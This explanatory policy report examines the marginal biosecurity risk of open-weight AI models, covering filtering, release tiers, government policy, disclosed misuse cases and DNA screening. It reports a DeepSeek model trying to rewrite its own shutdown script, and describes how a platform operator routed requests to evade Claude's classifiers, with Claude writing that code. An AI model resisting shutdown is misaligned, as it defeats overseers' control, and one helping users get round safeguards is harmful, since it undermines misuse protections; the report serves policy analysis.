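marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The marginal risk of a new open model depends on what people could already do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people a year seriously try to build a certain weapon, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success using books, search engines and existing models. The expected number of successes is 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years on average. If the new model raises each person's chance to 3 in 10,000, the expected number rises to 0.015 a year. The marginal risk is the difference, 0.010 a year, or one additional expected success per century.

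If an older open model had already raised the chance to 2.5 in 10,000, the marginal risk would fall to 0.0025 additional successes a year, or one every 400 years, even though the new model is just as capable. This is why developers often compare a new model with the open models already available.

The method can miss risk that builds up as many developers use it in turn. If ten releases each raise the chance of success by 10% over the one before, every developer can correctly say that its model adds little, but together the releases multiply the original chance by about 2.6. OpenAI's researchers raised the same worry when they released gpt-oss.

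A release can also change how many people try. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that a model could attract more people to the work by making it seem more achievable. If the new model in the first version of the example also doubled the number of attempts to 100, expected successes would rise to 0.03 a year, and the marginal risk would be 0.025 instead of 0.010. A trial that assigns a task to volunteers can't measure this effect.

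Turning the results of a trial into an estimate of risk is mostly guesswork. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the laboratory trial found that models made people five times as likely to succeed. They predicted that this would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. One reason the second number might be smaller is that beginners account for only part of the danger. If they accounted for a quarter of it, and only they benefited, the total risk would be

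0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

times what it was. On the same assumption, the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated would raise the total by about 10%. The quarter is purely illustrative, and a different share would change both results.

### Whether a model adds anything to a search engine

Others shared LeCun's view that people can get the information from Google. In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models provided no information that wasn't already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes the commission and agrees that access to the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. The trials by RAND and OpenAI supported this conclusion, though neither was large enough to rule out a modest effect.

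The study by Zhang and colleagues showed that the claim is no longer true of work at a computer. The information may all have been online, but the people without models couldn't find it, understand it or put it together. A model can therefore give extra help without adding new information, and only evidence that it gives no extra help would be reassuring.

For laboratory work, the claim has more support. Active Site's trial found that models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in completing the core tasks. But people with models got further, and some of those who failed had followed bad advice that newer models are less likely to give. The best reading is that the models of 2025 helped people much more than a search engine did in working out what to do, and perhaps a little more in doing it.

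The comparison between people using a language model and people using only a search engine is also becoming out of date, because web searches now often return an answer written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues had to make participants avoid the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, and Active Site had to block them. Otherwise, the search-only groups would have been using a language model too.

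The alternatives to an open-weight model include closed models as well as search engines. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. If closed models answer so readily, an equally capable open model adds little. As companies strengthen the safeguards on closed models, there are more questions that only an open model will answer, so the open model's marginal risk rises even though the model itself hasn't changed.

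Search engines and closed models also leave records that investigators may be able to obtain, which a model on an offline computer does not.

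## Release decisions and safeguards outside the model

The two main chances to limit misuse of an open-weight model come before release, when the developer can withhold the weights or change the model, and later, when suppliers can refuse to sell an attacker the necessary materials. The first depends on what every developer does, including careless ones.

### The least protected release

A person looking for weapons guidance can choose any published open-weight model. If nine developers filter their training data and a tenth doesn't, that person can download the tenth developer's model. The danger therefore depends on the most capable model released without an effective filter.

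*Red Lines* (2026), a paper on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. Suppose that each of seven developers has a 90% chance of filtering well, independently of the others. The chance that all seven do so is

0.9^7 ≈ 48%

Real developers influence one another, and these seven answer to the same government, so one government rule could change all their decisions at once. Without such a rule, at least one unfiltered release is quite likely even if most companies are careful.

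A single developer's filter still helps if its model is more capable than the others. Attackers then have to use a weaker unfiltered model until someone releases an equally capable unfiltered one. That may not take long, since GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and Beam in November.

Few leading developers of open models are known to filter weapons information out of their training data. OpenAI removed some from the data for gpt-oss. Reflection left such filtering to future models and released Beam without it, even though Beam scored higher than any other open model on SecureBio's pathogen test. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai remove this material.

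### Withholding the most capable models

The best argument for withholding weights is that a release is permanent. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* accepts that DeepSeek's v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that developers should test for danger before each release because they can't take a model back. Its example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Copies kept circulating after the original was withdrawn.

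DeepSeek adopted a version of this approach on 3 December 2026. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
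|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

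A single dangerous ability can put an otherwise unremarkable model in a high tier. This avoids the mistake of judging a model's biological risk by how far it lags behind closed models overall.

Before releasing any model openly, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without these filters and 12% with them. But testing without filters shows only what an ordinary user of the downloaded model would get. In its worst-case test of gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and retrained the model.

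A weakness of the lowest tier is that it depends on what other developers have already released. DeepSeek can publish a dangerous model under standard procedures if someone else has published a more dangerous one. That makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, but one careless release weakens the standard for every developer who uses the same rule.

The highest tier depends on the progress of closed models. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January so it could improve its safeguards. If closed developers slow down and open ones don't, more open models will reach the tier with the strictest conditions.

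DeepSeek enforces these rules itself. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal, product and operations, and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for top-tier models. Liu doubts that companies will always keep voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

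Critics of withholding can reply that other companies may release equally capable models anyway. A closed model's abilities can also spread through distillation, in which other developers train their models on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using such exchanges to train its Qwen models. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in making this accusation.

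Anthropic also reports from its own research that distillation can help give a new model dangerous biological abilities even when the exchanges with Claude contain little biology, because the new model learns to reason better. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Keeping weights private is therefore more likely to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it.

### Filtering, testing and then releasing

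A developer can instead filter weapons information out of the training data, test the model by trying to make it as dangerous as a skilled attacker could, and release it if the result is acceptable. The model keeps nearly all of its general abilities, and users can still run it privately. The developer could provide the filtered knowledge only to approved laboratories, for instance through removable modules.

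A skilled group can still retrain a model whose training data was filtered, or give it the documents that were removed. Tests done before release also go out of date as attackers' methods and search tools improve. If the developer justifies the release by pointing to equally capable open models, its decision is only as careful as the decisions to release those models.

Filtering before release still seems better than releasing the same model unfiltered, unless the filter removes knowledge that many legitimate users need.

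### Releasing freely

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. "What's the alternative?" he asked in a September 2026 interview with Hall. He argues that malicious actors could get comparable models elsewhere, and questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI systems.

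Openness can also help defenders. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defensive security, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. An open model lets these academics do their work without a company's permission.

Stoica's first argument is strong against a restriction that applies only to American companies, because Chinese open models are already widely used. It is weaker if Chinese developers hold back their most capable models too, as DeepSeek now says it may. Even a temporary restriction could help if governments used the time to improve other safeguards.

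His worry about concentrated power is a good reason to keep releasing capable models, but a weaker reason to leave weapons information in them. People can still use a filtered model to write software, translate or run a business's customer service without depending on a large AI company. Filtering is a bigger problem for biologists, since a broad filter may leave them dependent on closed models for their own subject.

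### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary covers sources in broad terms, so it would not show whether a particular set of weapons instructions was in the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some other documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

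The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At six operations per parameter and token, and counting only the parameters that Beam uses at one time, its training took about

6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is a third of the threshold, even though Beam scored high on the pathogen test. Further training after pretraining would add to the total, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Still, the amount of computation used in training poorly predicts what a model knows about one dangerous subject.

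The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. That could end access to a closed model, but it would not remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

### American policy

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain AI models during the 30 days before release. The White House showed companies a framework for these reviews in August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the White House is asking developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework exempts open models.

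Review before release is arguably more valuable for open models, because a closed developer can add safeguards after release. A defender of the exemption could answer that open models trail closed ones, so reviews of closed models give early warning of what open models will soon be able to do. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, because the framework selects models by their cyber capabilities. Xinhua's sources say the government might review open models later if their capabilities increase sharply.

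By testing Chinese open models, CAISI can warn people about weights that are already public, but it can't stop a release. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards, possibly through CAISI, instead of relying on voluntary consultation.

Export controls can't recall published weights either. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that the controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

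### The debate in Beijing

China's government has supported open models but has not promised to keep doing so. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judge that this support played a substantial role in the models' development but might not continue. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees a tension between these goals that the government has not yet resolved.

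Webster points out that Chinese officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they presumably did not consider the models unacceptably risky. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the authorities monitor the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change officials' minds. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might also decide that models with serious biological risks are too dangerous to release.

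Chinese officials have considered restrictions for other reasons. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in which the main concerns were national security and control over advanced technology. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models.

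These controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). They are aimed at transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad, which open weights allow. But an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas. The government would therefore be able to block open releases, but it has not stopped these two companies.

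### What Anthropic could see

All five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and much of the work could also have led to medicines or a better understanding of disease.

The first case began in May, when an automated classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

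Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models, so the scientists didn't need to know which model had the weakest safeguards. The operator also added a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator described the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

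In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning risky work on a virus. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

The classifiers did not block the other three projects. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The user accessed Claude through a reseller with more than a dozen customers, whose logins shared internet connections with a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The other two projects involved toxins with both medical and harmful uses. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports.

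Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, not to block every project with a possible harmful use. Anthropic concludes that filters can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions from technical questions. A company also needs to know who its users are, keep some records of what they do, and reserve the most sensitive capabilities for approved researchers.

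If the same scientists had used an open model on their own computers, no classifier would have blocked their requests and Anthropic would have had no accounts to investigate. Anthropic's evidence also covers only people who chose Claude. In a separate case involving conventional weapons, someone in China built targeting software with Claude while running another model on a private network. Anthropic learned about the private model because the user connected it to the targeting software.

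The scientists went to considerable trouble to get access to Claude, which suggests they found it more useful than the models they could run themselves. As open models improve, such users will have less reason to risk being seen.

### Screening DNA orders

Some safeguards work equally well whether a person got instructions from a local model, a closed model or a book. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which many biology projects need and laboratories usually buy from specialist suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

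On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a new policy for screening synthetic DNA orders. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software.

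The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. This gap matters a great deal because a person planning an attack is unlikely to buy the materials with a federal research grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

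The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S.3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would close much of this gap by making screening and customer checks mandatory for suppliers. It was not yet law on 12 November, when NTI urged Congress to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed when that Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

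Mandatory screening would still miss some orders. Teran reports criticism that S.3741 relies on similarity to known sequences, while AI design tools can produce sequences that work the same way but look different. Some proposals would instead have suppliers predict what a sequence does. NTI wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. In computer tests, open language models have already made some progress at disguising sequences, so better models could weaken screening as well as provide instructions.

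Foreign suppliers are another gap in screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

DNA screening does little against chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For those, governments rely on separate controls on precursor chemicals, radioactive sources and nuclear material.
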